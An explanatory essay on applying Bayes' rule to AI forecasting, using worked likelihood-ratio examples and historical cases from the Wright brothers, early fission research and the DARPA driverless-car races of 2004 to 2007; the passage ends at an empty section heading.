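# How forecasters should weigh unimpressive AI demonstrations and grand claims

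## What a demonstration tells a forecaster

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, especially the arrival of general AI, a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters cannot observe that arrival in advance, so they rely on demonstrations of what systems can do now and on what developers and their supporters say about them. A poor demonstration can accompany an ambitious goal. *DARPA Grand Challenge* (Fulton and Pransky, 2004) reports that in March 2004 fifteen driverless vehicles attempted a 142-mile course through the Mojave desert, and the best of them travelled 7.4 miles. The race was organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose *Congressional Mandate* page linked it to a goal set by Congress that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Should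 the race have made a sensible observer think that goal was nearer or further off?

The same puzzle comes up with three kinds of demonstration. A crude prototype does a little of the intended job badly, and the forecaster has to guess how often such prototypes lead to good later versions. In a failed competition, the system attempts a public test and falls short, so the forecaster has to judge how likely that failure was even if the technology was on its way. A narrow superhuman result, such as a chess program beating the world champion, surpasses the best humans at one task and is modest only in breadth, because the system cannot do other tasks.

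A capability claim made alongside a demonstration is separate evidence. Such a claim is a statement by a developer or supporter about what a system can do or will soon do, and people make these statements for many reasons besides knowing them to be true. A legislature, for instance, can set an ambitious target to hurry engineers. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, later called the one-third target "pretty aggressive" and said the Army would fall well short of it, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

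It also helps to check that the claim and the demonstration concern the same thing. *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* (O'Rourke, 2006) quotes the law's wording as "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A vehicle driven by a person at a distant console would apparently have counted towards the goal. DARPA's race was for vehicles that drove themselves, which is much harder.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

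A forecaster's *prior* is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects the three quantities:

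$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was.

Alan Turing explained the rule to codebreakers during the Second World War with an example in his paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of something else. Turing called these figures "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If a man died in bed, how likely is it that he died of heart failure?

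Of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed. The other 48 die of other causes, 12 of them in bed. Heart failure therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 deaths in bed, or 40%. A shorter way is to multiply the prior odds of 1/4 by the likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, which gives posterior odds of 2/3, again a probability of 40%.

### A forecast of 20%

Now put general AI in the place of heart failure. A forecaster gives a 20% probability to general AI by some date, and a developer has announced a demonstration for next month. The forecaster thinks it will succeed with probability 0.9 if general AI is coming by that date, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. (The second number is high because plenty of futures without general AI still contain good demonstrations.)

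If the demonstration succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds go from 0.25 to 0.375, and the forecast rises from 20% to about 27%.

If it fails, the forecaster uses the probabilities of failure, 0.1 and 0.4. Their ratio is 0.25, so the odds drop to 0.0625 and the forecast falls to about 6%.

So failure lowers the forecast by 14 percentage points, while success raises it by only 7. The drop is larger because the forecaster already thought success was more likely than failure, with an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The initial 20% forecast therefore already reflected most of the good news. A success that everyone expected should change a forecast only a little, even if the audience responds enthusiastically.

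The failure doesn't rule out the hypothesis either. It occurs in one in ten of the futures that contain general AI, so the forecast falls to 6% rather than zero. In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that people argue as though a true theory could have no failures and a false one no successes. He advises lowering confidence a little when contrary evidence comes in, and waiting for more.

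Next, weight each posterior by how likely it was:

$$0.66 \times 27.3\% + 0.34 \times 5.9\% = 18\% + 2\% = 20\%$$

The average equals the prior whatever numbers the example uses. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named the general rule that the average posterior, over all the results one might see, must equal the prior. This holds because the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true and the demonstration succeeds, plus the probability that it is true and the demonstration fails. In the example, these are 18% and 2%, which add up to the prior of 20%. The demonstration's result determines which of the two is relevant, but it can't change their sum beforehand.

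*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a more lopsided case. An analyst considers it equally likely that a process succeeds half the time, like a fair coin, or at some unknown rate. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the "unknown rate" hypothesis to 84%. A sixth success, now about 80% likely, would add only 6 points, while a failure, about 20% likely, would subtract 24. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel. Metodiev and colleagues argue that if imagining the possible results gives an analyst reason to change the forecast, the analyst specified the original models wrongly or incompletely.

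If a successful demonstration counts for a hypothesis, a failed one has to count against it. Enthusiasts and sceptics both commonly break this rule by reading every outcome as support for their view. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where a wicked life was taken as proof of guilt and so was a virtuous one, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. A supporter of AI would make the same mistake by taking a successful demonstration as proof that general AI is near and a failed one as proof that the developers are aiming high. A sceptic would make it by taking failure as proof of hype and success as proof that the demonstration was rigged.

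### Predictable direction, unpredictable average

A forecaster can still sometimes predict which way the next piece of evidence will point, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero offsets the likely small rise. In the example above, the forecaster should also expect a rise, at odds of about two to one, even while thinking that general AI probably won't arrive by the date.

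There is still a limit on how large a rise anyone can expect. According to Carlsmith, the chance that a probability will later grow by a factor of *x* can never be more than 1 in *x*. A forecaster at 20% can give at most a one-in-four chance to ever reaching 80%, because a higher chance would by itself put the average of their possible future estimates above 20%.

Forecasters can check their current estimates against how they expect to react to future systems. Carlsmith once put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability of the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. These figures implied that once such a system existed, Carlsmith would put the danger at only about 8%. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that, and decided that the 5% had been too low. The same check works for forecasts of general AI. If a forecaster is at 5% now, they can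 consistently give at most a one-in-four chance that next year's systems will bring them to 20%. A forecaster who thinks that rise is more likely than not must therefore change at least one of their numbers, and it may well be today's 5%.

The test assumes that the later reaction will be sound. Carlsmith's counterexample is a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but who shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. This matters for demonstrations because developers stage some of them to produce a strong reaction, and a forecaster who expects to be dazzled by one of these has learned about the staging rather than the AI.

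### Impressive is not the same as informative

A result is informative to the extent that it was more probable in one future than in the other, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. That isn't quite the same as being impressive, since people call a result impressive when it looks difficult or when they hadn't thought a machine could do it.

Intelligence analysts have met this problem too. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of Bayes' rule, calls evidence "diagnostic" when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, he imagines a great power that has threatened a small neighbour for months and now moves troops to the border. This alarming move hardly changes the odds of invasion. If the great power doesn't mean to invade, it is either bullying its neighbour or applying no extreme pressure at all, and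 the months of threats have all but ruled out the second possibility. A bully would move troops as well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

"No general AI by the date" is a catch-all of the same sort. It covers futures in which AI stagnates and futures in which AI steadily improves at one task after another without becoming general. Suppose the 0.6 in the worked example was a blend of two parts steady narrow progress, where the demonstration succeeds with probability 0.85, and one part stagnation, where it succeeds with probability 0.1. If earlier results rule out stagnation, success becomes almost as likely without general AI by the date as with it. The likelihood ratio for a success falls from 1.5 to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. With the starting forecast held at 20% for comparison, the same demonstration now raises it only to about 21%, even though the engineering is just as impressive.

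For the same reason, a string of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. Turing states this condition, and Zlotnick's analysts repeatedly encountered it. Two successes with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the forecast from 20% to 36%. In the blended version, however, the first success has already made stagnation much less likely, so the second has a ratio of only about 1.1, and the forecast rises only to about 29%.

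An unimpressive demonstration can also be informative. A prototype might barely work, but use a method that shouldn't work at all if the sceptics are right. Suppose it had a 30% chance of getting that far if general AI is coming by the forecast date, and a 3% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises a forecast of 20% to 71%.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Forecasters have to use judgement to estimate how likely a demonstration is to succeed in a future with general AI and in one without, because nobody has a record of many such futures from which to count. Zlotnick reports an objection from within the agency that analysts will disagree about the exact figure. The rule's defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly. That seems a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted.

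Turing was also guessing. In one example, a codebreaker wonders whether a cipher follows a particular rule, and Turing puts the prior at about 1 in 5,000,000, partly by multiplying a "complete guess" by another that was "not quite as much in the air". The guesswork hardly mattered because three intercepted messages fitted the rule with a likelihood ratio of roughly 300 million, which brought the odds to about 60 to 1 in its favour. Had the prior been ten times too high, the odds would still have been 6 to 1 in favour. A demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is much weaker evidence, so small disagreements about the inputs still affect the answer.

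In the table, the prior is always 20%, and the chance of success if general AI is coming by the date is always 0.9. Only the chance of success if it isn't coming by then varies.

| Chance of success if general AI is not coming by the date | Overall chance of success beforehand | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 66% | 27% | 6% |
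| 0.85 | 86% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The top row has the same arithmetic as the medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), where one patient in five is sick and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Medical researchers can measure those rates by testing enough patients, but two reasonable people could pick different rows for an AI demonstration and never find out who was right.

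The probabilities in the historical cases that follow are therefore illustrative. They show what a forecaster would have to believe for a demonstration to justify a given change in the forecast, and a reader who disagrees with one can substitute another and redo the calculation. Even then, some care is needed, because people tend to read too much into weak signals and too little into strong ones, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes. Turing's warning about the cipher also applies with more force to AI. The calculation covers only the theories that somebody has thought of, and there may be "other theories not yet suggested".

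## Whether a crude prototype shows that the goal is near

People who build a crude prototype usually present it as the first step towards doing the whole job well. Critics of AI have long replied that a first step may not lead to further progress. Yudkowsky warns of nearly the opposite, that a technology can look decades away when it has almost arrived.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s several groups built programs that translated simple sentences, and some researchers expected fully automatic translation to follow soon. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the problem, came to think these researchers had misread their early results. In his best-known example, which Asia Times (2020) quotes, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

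Readers know that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program of the time had no information about the sizes of boxes and pens, and a bigger dictionary or a better grammar wouldn't have supplied it. Bar-Hillel complained that researchers were neglecting partly automated translation, which they already knew how to do, because they believed fully automated translation was "just around the corner".

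He called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based much of his criticism of AI on it. Dreyfus objected to the assumption that a "continuum" ran from the earliest programs to AI, which made every better program look like a step closer. In 2012 he compared people who made this assumption to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that they will reach the sky if they keep going. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

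The climber and the monkey in these analogies do gain height, so a critic who uses this argument can accept every result the developers report and still deny that the method will reach the goal, because a serious problem may lie further along. For Dreyfus, that problem was common sense, the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) updated the argument. Supporters had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. Mitchell explains that people readily accept such descriptions because seeing, walking and conversation feel easy to us, so when a machine does something we find hard, we assume it will soon do the easy things too.

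The expert systems of the 1980s show how a prototype can mislead forecasters. Programmers wrote down the rules that specialists said they followed, but the programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on common sense, which nobody had thought to write down. A prototype can work well on the cases its builders have in mind and give no sign that anything is missing.

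### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He argues that no AI result will serve as a fire alarm for general AI, since someone will always be able to call the latest success a narrow trick.

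He gives several reasons for expecting the evidence to stay this unclear. One is that the people who built the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor thought success was far off only a few years before they achieved it. Another is that a technology arrives when the best-informed group works out how to build it, while everyone else is judging from what an average researcher knows.

Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student to reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. An expert who finds the work painfully difficult with today's tools may therefore be wrong to expect it to stay that difficult.

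He also doubted that experts who called general AI distant based the claim on any model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. Systems were then scoring 50% to 60%.

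A survey of AI researchers gave him further grounds for doubt. Their combined forecast put even odds on the automation of every occupation 121 years away, but when the survey asked others about every task instead, the answer was 44 years. (The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the first group had just dated a series of increasingly difficult jobs.)

### What the builders and their critics expected

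Wilbur Wright later said that he had made the prediction Yudkowsky attributes to him. In a speech of November 1908, which appears in the collection Aviation Quotations, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. He was accepting a medal and telling a joke against himself. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's argument, gives the figure as a thousand years.

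Better evidence comes from 1901 itself. The brothers' second glider disappointed them that summer, and Wilbur went home discouraged. About four weeks later, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) told engineers in Chicago that builders already had adequate wings and engines but lacked a way to balance and steer. Once somebody solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". So even if he had no idea how long flight would take, he had a definite view of what was missing.

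In 1903 the newspapers were following Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, rather than the Wright brothers. Langley had built a piloted aeroplane with War Department money, and on 7 October it fell into the Potomac river. Two days later a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. After Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December, the paper advised him to stop wasting his time, but the Wrights flew on 17 December.

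The editorial's prediction was spectacularly wrong, but it was hardly a serious forecast. The passage in If Anyone Builds It shows that the writer got the millions of years by comparing engineers with the evolution of birds' wings. The War Department's report was more careful. It said that a machine of "practical utility" on Langley's lines would need years of further work, which was not foolish even in the month of the first flight. The engineer Octave Chanute, who had just visited the Wrights' camp, called their machine the most promising attempt yet made. He was one of the few people in a position to know, which fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed group.

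Yudkowsky's account of the physicist Enrico Fermi needs more correction. He says that in 1939, three years before running the first reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The story comes from Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction several years earlier. Physicists had just learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits. Fermi called this a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent.

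Nobody at Columbia had yet looked for those neutrons. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and a colleague found them in a single afternoon, and Fermi also found them in an experiment of his own. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens record that Fermi reconsidered his position that month. His 10% was a prior about a quantity that hadn't been measured, and he held it for about five weeks. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that useful power was fifty years away, but Yudkowsky had lost the source.

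Szilard's own experience supports Yudkowsky's argument better. He tried and failed to get a chain reaction from beryllium and then from indium, so on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. When he heard about fission in January, he sent a telegram to get the patent back. The first reactor ran less than four years after he had given up.

Once fission was known, however, some physicists thought its use might be near. According to Badash and colleagues, Ernest Lawrence wrote to colleagues that useful nuclear energy might not be so far away after all, while the British physicist George Thomson gave a power source an even chance and thought a bomb much less likely. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt that August, which Szilard drafted, called a large chain reaction "almost certain" in "the immediate future" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

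In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine." Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he meant it was impractical with the means and knowledge then available, and he was right about that. But people remembered the remark as a prediction, which also illustrates Yudkowsky's point about tools.

### The prototypes nobody remembers

Aeroplanes and reactors were both built, so we can't use them to estimate how often pessimists are right. Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was correct. A few examples are enough to show that expert pessimism is unreliable, but a forecaster needs to know how often it is wrong.

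Suppose experts say "decades away" about half of the technologies that will arrive within five years, and about 95% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the experts' doubts should lower a 20% forecast of arrival within five years to about 12%. Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that things look much the same until very near the end, would require experts to say "decades away" about close to 95% of the technologies that will arrive within five years as well. He chose his cases because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts make this mistake.

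To judge how strongly a prototype suggests that a technology is near, a forecaster would have to count the technologies that had prototypes but never arrived. No systematic count seems to exist, and making one would be difficult because abandoned prototypes are poorly documented and a technology that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

Mitchell lists disappointments including expert systems, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the self-driving cars promised for 2020. But she chose these to illustrate overconfidence, just as Yudkowsky chose his examples to illustrate the opposite. The success stories also contain many dead ends, such as Szilard's work with beryllium and indium. Wilbur Wright also mentioned two glider pioneers in his Chicago speech, Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, who died in crashes.

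The perceptron shows how hard it would be to count which prototypes succeeded. After Frank Rosenblatt introduced this simple neural network in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see and write. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could solve only very limited problems, and a historian counting prototypes in 1990 would probably have called the perceptron a failure. It is now recognized as the ancestor of the networks behind modern AI, so it was a real first step, but the goal was still more than half a century away.

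This example uses invented figures in place of a count. If 95% of the technologies that arrive by a given date had a crude prototype beforehand, and so did 70% of those that don't, seeing a prototype has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Seeing none has a ratio of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. A prototype would therefore raise a forecast of 20% to 25%, while the absence of one would lower it to 4%.

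On these figures, a prototype is only weak evidence of success, because nearly everything that succeeds has one first, and so does much that fails. The result depends mostly on the 70% of failures assumed to have had a prototype, and nobody knows the true figure. If only 30% of the failures had one, the forecast would rise to 44%, and if 95% of them did, the prototype wouldn't change the forecast at all.

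Dreyfus's position requires something close to that last case. He held that limited early success gives no valid basis for predicting the final result. This is correct if "basis" means a guarantee, but it is too strong as a claim about evidence. Some ideas fail before anyone can build even a bad version, and a prototype rules out that kind of failure. However, AI has had crude prototypes since the 1950s, so a forecaster's prior should already include the small increase in probability they justify, and another prototype of the same kind adds very little.

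### Common sense and language models

Dreyfus specified the obstacle rather than only saying that one might exist, and that makes his view testable. Papert attacked him for this at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reproduced by The Daily Papert, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have since overcome much of this obstacle. They handle Bar-Hillel's box and pen example easily, although nobody gave them a list of facts about the sizes of things. They reached about 90% accuracy on Winograd schemas in 2019. If Anyone Builds It notes that by late 2024 the models could often recognise sarcasm and irony too.

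In 2021 Mitchell still regarded common sense as the barrier. She suspected that high scores often came from shortcuts, statistical patterns in a test that let a system find the right answer without the skill the test was supposed to measure. This is a good reason to distrust any single score, but it explains less well how systems answer questions their users have just made up. GPT-3 now looks like the weakest of Mitchell's examples because it had the breadth that earlier systems lacked. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

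Dreyfus was closer to the truth about the programs he knew best. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe an early split in AI between a school that used logic and a school that used statistics. The prototypes Hubert Dreyfus criticised in the 1960s mostly came from the logic school, while language models descend from the statistical one. A forecaster would have lost by betting either that hand-written rules would succeed or that no machine would acquire common sense.

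Forecasters shortened their timelines as AI overcame the obstacle. According to If Anyone Builds It, the combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of general AI, as that site defines it, moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. People who had shared Dreyfus's view of the difficulty had good reason to revise their estimates substantially, whether or not these forecasters revised theirs by the right amount.

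### Which prototypes are worth more

A prototype deserves more weight when it overcomes the obstacle that experts had already identified as the hard one. Wilbur Wright described an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour, but that nobody could balance or steer. The Wright brothers' 1900 glider was much less impressive, managing only about two minutes of free gliding in total, but it responded to its controls better than they had hoped. By the end of 1902, after adding a movable tail, they had made about a thousand controlled glides, some longer than 600 feet.

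Suppose that 60% of the projects that will soon succeed can show the hard part working, compared with 10% of those that won't. Seeing the hard part work then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises a forecast of 20% to 60%, whereas an ordinary prototype raised it to only 25%.

It also matters whether the prototype's remaining faults have a known fix. The gliders had no engine, but Chanute had told the same Chicago audience that steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. That same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that a useful flying machine would require some new metal or new force. Anyone comparing the two claims could have seen that the obstacle Newcomb described was already getting smaller.

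Fission is a closer example, because the prototype failed. In 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. For a while they believed this setup would sustain a chain reaction. Then the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water was absorbing too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting.

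Szilard calculated that July that graphite would probably work better than water. Early in 1940 he read a paper by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on a similar experiment with water, and concluded from it that water had very nearly worked. Szilard thought this failure was excellent news, since graphite should be enough of an improvement to succeed. When he asked Fermi what he thought of the paper, Fermi said "Not much." The reactor of 1942 used graphite.

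Sometimes people know how to solve the remaining problem and need only enough resources to do it. Badash and colleagues report that Niels Bohr dismissed the idea of a bomb in April 1939 because separating enough of the right kind of uranium would take the efforts of an entire country. The United States later made an effort on roughly that scale. A forecaster in Bohr's position would have needed to estimate how badly a government might want a bomb, which no prototype could have shown.

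This all depends on the experts naming the right obstacle, and they often don't. Even Wilbur Wright, who was right about control, was wrong to think the other problems were minor. The published tables for wing design turned out to be unreliable, so the brothers tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They then found that nobody had a usable theory of propellers. If there is only an even chance that the experts have picked the real obstacle, and overcoming the wrong one is no stronger evidence than an ordinary prototype, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 1.9, and the forecast of 20% rises to 33%.

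## What a failed competition shows: the robot car races of 2004 to 2007

DARPA held two desert races for driverless vehicles, in 2004 and 2005, and a third race in a mock city in 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, five finished the second, and six of eleven finished the third. Several teams competed in more than one race. These results raise the questions of how much weight forecasters should have given the 2004 failure at the time, and how much the 2005 success should have changed their views.

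### What went wrong in 2004

Official accounts give fifteen starters, but Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reports that two teams withdrew just before the race, so thirteen vehicles ran. Five never got clear of the starting area. According to Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, one vehicle's brakes locked, one circled the wrong way, one flipped over, one brushed a wall and one hit a concrete obstacle. The other eight traveled between 0.45 and 7.4 miles, according to SIGNAL's *Racing Toward Robotics*.

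About three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of more than 2,000 GPS points marking the route. Following the points was easier than the vehicle's other tasks, which were to detect rocks and fences between them and to ignore things that only looked like obstacles.

Some vehicles were too cautious. *The Day Vehicles Started Driving Themselves* (2004), an eyewitness report, recounts that robots in earlier DARPA tests would not cross shallow puddles or tall weeds because they treated them as barriers. In the race, TerraMax, a five-ton military truck that could push concrete bunkers aside, repeatedly backed away from bushes, and its run ended after 1.2 miles. A member of its team told SIGNAL that a vehicle had to tell a three-foot rock from a three-foot tumbleweed.

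Other faults were more mundane. The Golem Group's pickup stalled on a hill at 5.2 miles because its builders had limited the accelerator to half its range.

The vehicle that went furthest was Sandstorm, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University. On the day, the team's technical adviser said that it had knocked off its front fender and lost its sensors. The team's later analysis, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), gives a different explanation. Sandstorm's sensors detected the fence posts at a road crossing, but the steering software adjusted the path too little and in the wrong place, so the vehicle hit them. Later, at a hairpin bend, a filter discarded the laser readings because the planned route changed direction too sharply, although those readings had classified the terrain reasonably well. Sandstorm continued by satellite position alone,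 cut the corner, dropped a wheel over the edge and ended up on a rock.

This matters for a forecast because software that mishandles good data is usually easier to fix than sensors that can't collect it. Nagle drew the opposite lesson from the same crashes. Sandstorm's lasers each scanned a single line across the terrain, and Nagle concluded that such scanners "aren't going to solve this problem". The car that won the next race used five of them, so even an expert who knows that a system failed can be wrong about what the failure rules out.

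### How people read the failure

DARPA officials had never expected any team to complete the course, according to SIGNAL. That report came out after the race, when the organisers had reason to claim low expectations, but other evidence supports it. Scientific American wrote later that year that most robots could "barely get across a lab floor", in a passage that DARPA (2006) quoted in a report to Congress. William Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, sounded more confident before the race, when he was quoted in Machine Design's *GPS and perception sensors guide the Red Team's driverless desert racer* as saying that people "overdo the sensing/navigation aspect of the design".

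Opinions afterwards were mixed. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said it hadn't mattered whether anybody finished, since the aim was to get people interested in the problem. According to the eyewitness report, "it might be a while" before such machines took to the roads. In August 2004 Scientific American ran an article asking whether the race had been "the fiasco it appeared to be", and in December the magazine gave the race an award and called it "a resounding success".

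These verdicts can both be true. The driving was poor, but the race attracted more than a hundred applicants to a problem that few people had been working on. Neither fact is much help by itself in predicting when driverless cars would arrive, although the second is a reason to expect faster progress.

### Nineteen months later

On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles set off on a new 132-mile desert course. All but one went farther than Sandstorm had the year before, and five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

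TerraMax went from 1.2 miles in 2004 to the full 132 in 2005. Teams that didn't finish also improved. The team whose vehicle had flipped over at the start in 2004 reached 81 miles, and the team whose vehicle had circled the wrong way reached 66. The median distance across all vehicles rose from 0.75 miles in 2004 to 26 miles in 2005.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement between the two races. The 2004 course became steep and narrow after about five miles, while the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and left its worst mountain pass for the end. A mediocre vehicle could therefore go further in 2005 before reaching difficult terrain. But the five finishers also had to cross the pass, so the order of the hazards can't explain their success.

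Better trucks weren't the reason either. DARPA described the contest as largely "a software race", and said every vehicle in it was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team formed only in July 2004, four months after the first race, and was testing a complete prototype by December. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a car whose lasers measured the ground up to 25 metres ahead, while a camera covered the road further ahead and radar scanned for large obstacles up to 200 metres away. The software combined these readings into maps of the surroundings. Urmson and colleagues had recommended much the same change after Sandstorm's failure, because a vehicle with a map doesn't have to react to each laser scan separately.

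The vehicles also relied less on hand-written rules. Their software could learn which sensor readings meant passable ground after enough exposure to different terrain.

Testing also made a difference. In 2004 the Carnegie Mellon team had run out of time to check its software properly. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* reports that before the second race the team's two entries, Sandstorm and a newer vehicle, drove more than 3,500 km of desert trails. They came second and third. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) quotes a passage from the Stanford paper saying that Stanley probably wouldn't have finished if it had only followed the satellite points through the final mountain pass. Sandstorm had been following the points that way when it went off the road in 2004.

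*Computerized Car Is Champ* (Orenstein, 2005) quotes Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, as saying "The impossible has been achieved." A winner might be expected to say so, but DARPA also reported that the result had changed how people thought about the technology. Anyone who had watched the qualifying rounds should have been less surprised. The first vehicle to try the 2.5-mile test course completed it, including a tunnel that blocked satellite signals, and 23 of the 43 semi-finalists finished at least one run. Performance in those rounds was a good guide to performance in the race.

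### Levy and Murnane's left turn

In 2004, the year of the first race, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* that driving in traffic would be hard to automate. Their example was a left turn against oncoming cars. The driver faces "a wall of images and sounds" (quoted in the columnist John Naughton's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*) and has to judge the size, position and danger of everything in view. Computers are good at following rules, but Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine" (quoted in *The Future of Employment*) that anyone could write down the rules drivers use.

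Levy and Murnane's argument resembles Dreyfus's objection about common sense. People can drive without being able to explain how. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) traces this point to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that no amount of theory about cars could replace a driver's skill. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for driving, but they assumed that somebody would have to, when software can infer rules from examples.

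Google announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Susskind treats an earlier paper by Levy, Murnane and David Autor as one of several cases in which economists underestimated what machines would soon do. But the 2004 book was more careful than its reputation suggests. It called putting a driver's knowledge into software "at present enormously difficult" and made an exception for highly structured situations.

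The desert races hardly tested this claim, because the vehicles never met oncoming traffic. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the fast one could drive round it as it would a parked car.

The Urban Challenge of 2007 was a better test. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles in a staged city in California, and six of the eleven teams completed the course (DARPA, 2014). The year before, DARPA had told Congress that operating safely in places such as cities remained a challenge. A staged city is still much more orderly than a real one, so a defender of Levy and Murnane could reasonably have called it a structured situation. But by then the defence depended on the difference between a staged city and a real one, and no longer on the difficulty of turning left.

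### What pass or fail leaves out

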